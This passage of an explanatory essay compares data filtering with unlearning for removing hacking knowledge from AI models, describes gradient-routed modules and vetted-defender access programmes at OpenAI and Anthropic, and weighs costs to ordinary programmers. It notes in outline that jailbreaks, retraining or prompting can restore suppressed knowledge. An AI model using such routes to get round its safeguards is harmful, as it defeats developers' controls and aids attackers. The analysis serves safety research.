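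Filtering still seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues removed topics from a model trained on children's stories, then briefly retrained it on stories about those topics. Retraining raised the compute ratio on the removed topics from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions as uncertain as possible, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost the level of a model with nothing removed.

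### A full model for vetted defenders

To limit the harm to defenders, Li and colleagues proposed serving two versions of a model. The public would get the version with the knowledge removed, while approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, would get the full version under strict rules. If this worked, a large loss in computer security accuracy would matter less, because the people who most need that knowledge would be using the full model.

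The company has to check who its customers are and what they intend to do, which Li and colleagues compare to the "Know Your Customer" rules that banks follow. An identity document can show who someone is, but intentions are harder to verify. An employer's confirmation or a record of responsibly reported security flaws would help, though an honest employee's account can still be stolen. Strict checks also shut out people with good reasons to want access, such as students and volunteers who maintain free software.

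The arrangement depends on the company keeping both models on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. If it publishes the full model's weights, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall them. If it publishes only the reduced weights, defenders who rely on the download lose the knowledge, while an attacker can try to restore it. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the filtering study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only if the developer monitors every interface through which people can reach the model. Filtering is stronger, but O'Brien has since written that it isn't enough for downloadable models either, because attackers can retrain them or supply the missing information in a prompt. A company could still publish reduced weights and offer the full model to vetted users online.

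With unlearning, a company can make two versions of a model by adding a short training run, whereas filtering would require it to pretrain a second model. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this with GRAM, or gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. Training on a cybersecurity paper always updates the cybersecurity module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The company can later delete the module from the public version and keep it in the version for vetted users. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions.

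The method lets developers adjust the trade-off between separation and general ability. In the experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from the restricted topics. Going from never to always raised the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on restricted topics with their modules deleted. The shared weights learned something generally useful from the restricted stories but also kept more of the restricted knowledge. Repeating this with attack texts and testing the model on defenders' questions would show how much a model learns about defence by reading about attacks.

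Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as preliminary and says the company hasn't used the method in any production model. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### Access programmes in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic gave selected defenders special access to their models in 2026. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, it started with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified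 defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Individuals verify their identity on a web page, and companies apply for their teams through an OpenAI representative. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may restrict access where it can't see much of what users are doing, such as when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. This could exclude some real defenders, because a team investigating a break-in may have good reasons not to share its files. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a newer model.

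Anthropic was more restrictive. It judged its Mythos Preview model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release and gave access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

These programmes resemble the proposal by Li and colleagues, but they control access without reported removal of knowledge. Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI gave approved users a version that refuses less. If OpenAI's standard model still has most of the same knowledge, a jailbreak might expose it. The programmes show that companies can vet large numbers of defenders, but they provide no evidence about how well a public model with hacking knowledge removed would work.

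### Whether the protection is worth the cost

The best argument for removing hacking knowledge is that refusals and output filters leave it in the model. Roland and colleagues add that developers have to retune these safeguards for every release. A jailbroken assistant is probably most useful to a novice, who can't easily piece together an attack from manuals. With a good access programme, professional defenders would lose little, and removal would mainly disadvantage people who hadn't passed its checks.

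That last group is very large, though. Most people who write software are not security specialists, and few would apply for special access to build a website. They still depend on a model to flag a missing length check or an unsafe database query. If the public model loses that ability, the code it helps them write may be easier to attack.

The benefit is also uncertain. No one has shown that models with lower WMDP-Cyber scores give attackers less help in real attacks, and attackers can always use another model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that protection against hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods it reviews achieves.

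These results suggest that broadly removing hacking knowledge from a general-purpose model that helps people write code would probably do more harm than good. The case is stronger for removing narrow material that few programmers need, such as working exploits for industrial control systems, and giving vetted specialists access to it. A developer should still test whether the reduced model can find and fix ordinary vulnerabilities before relying on even this narrower removal.
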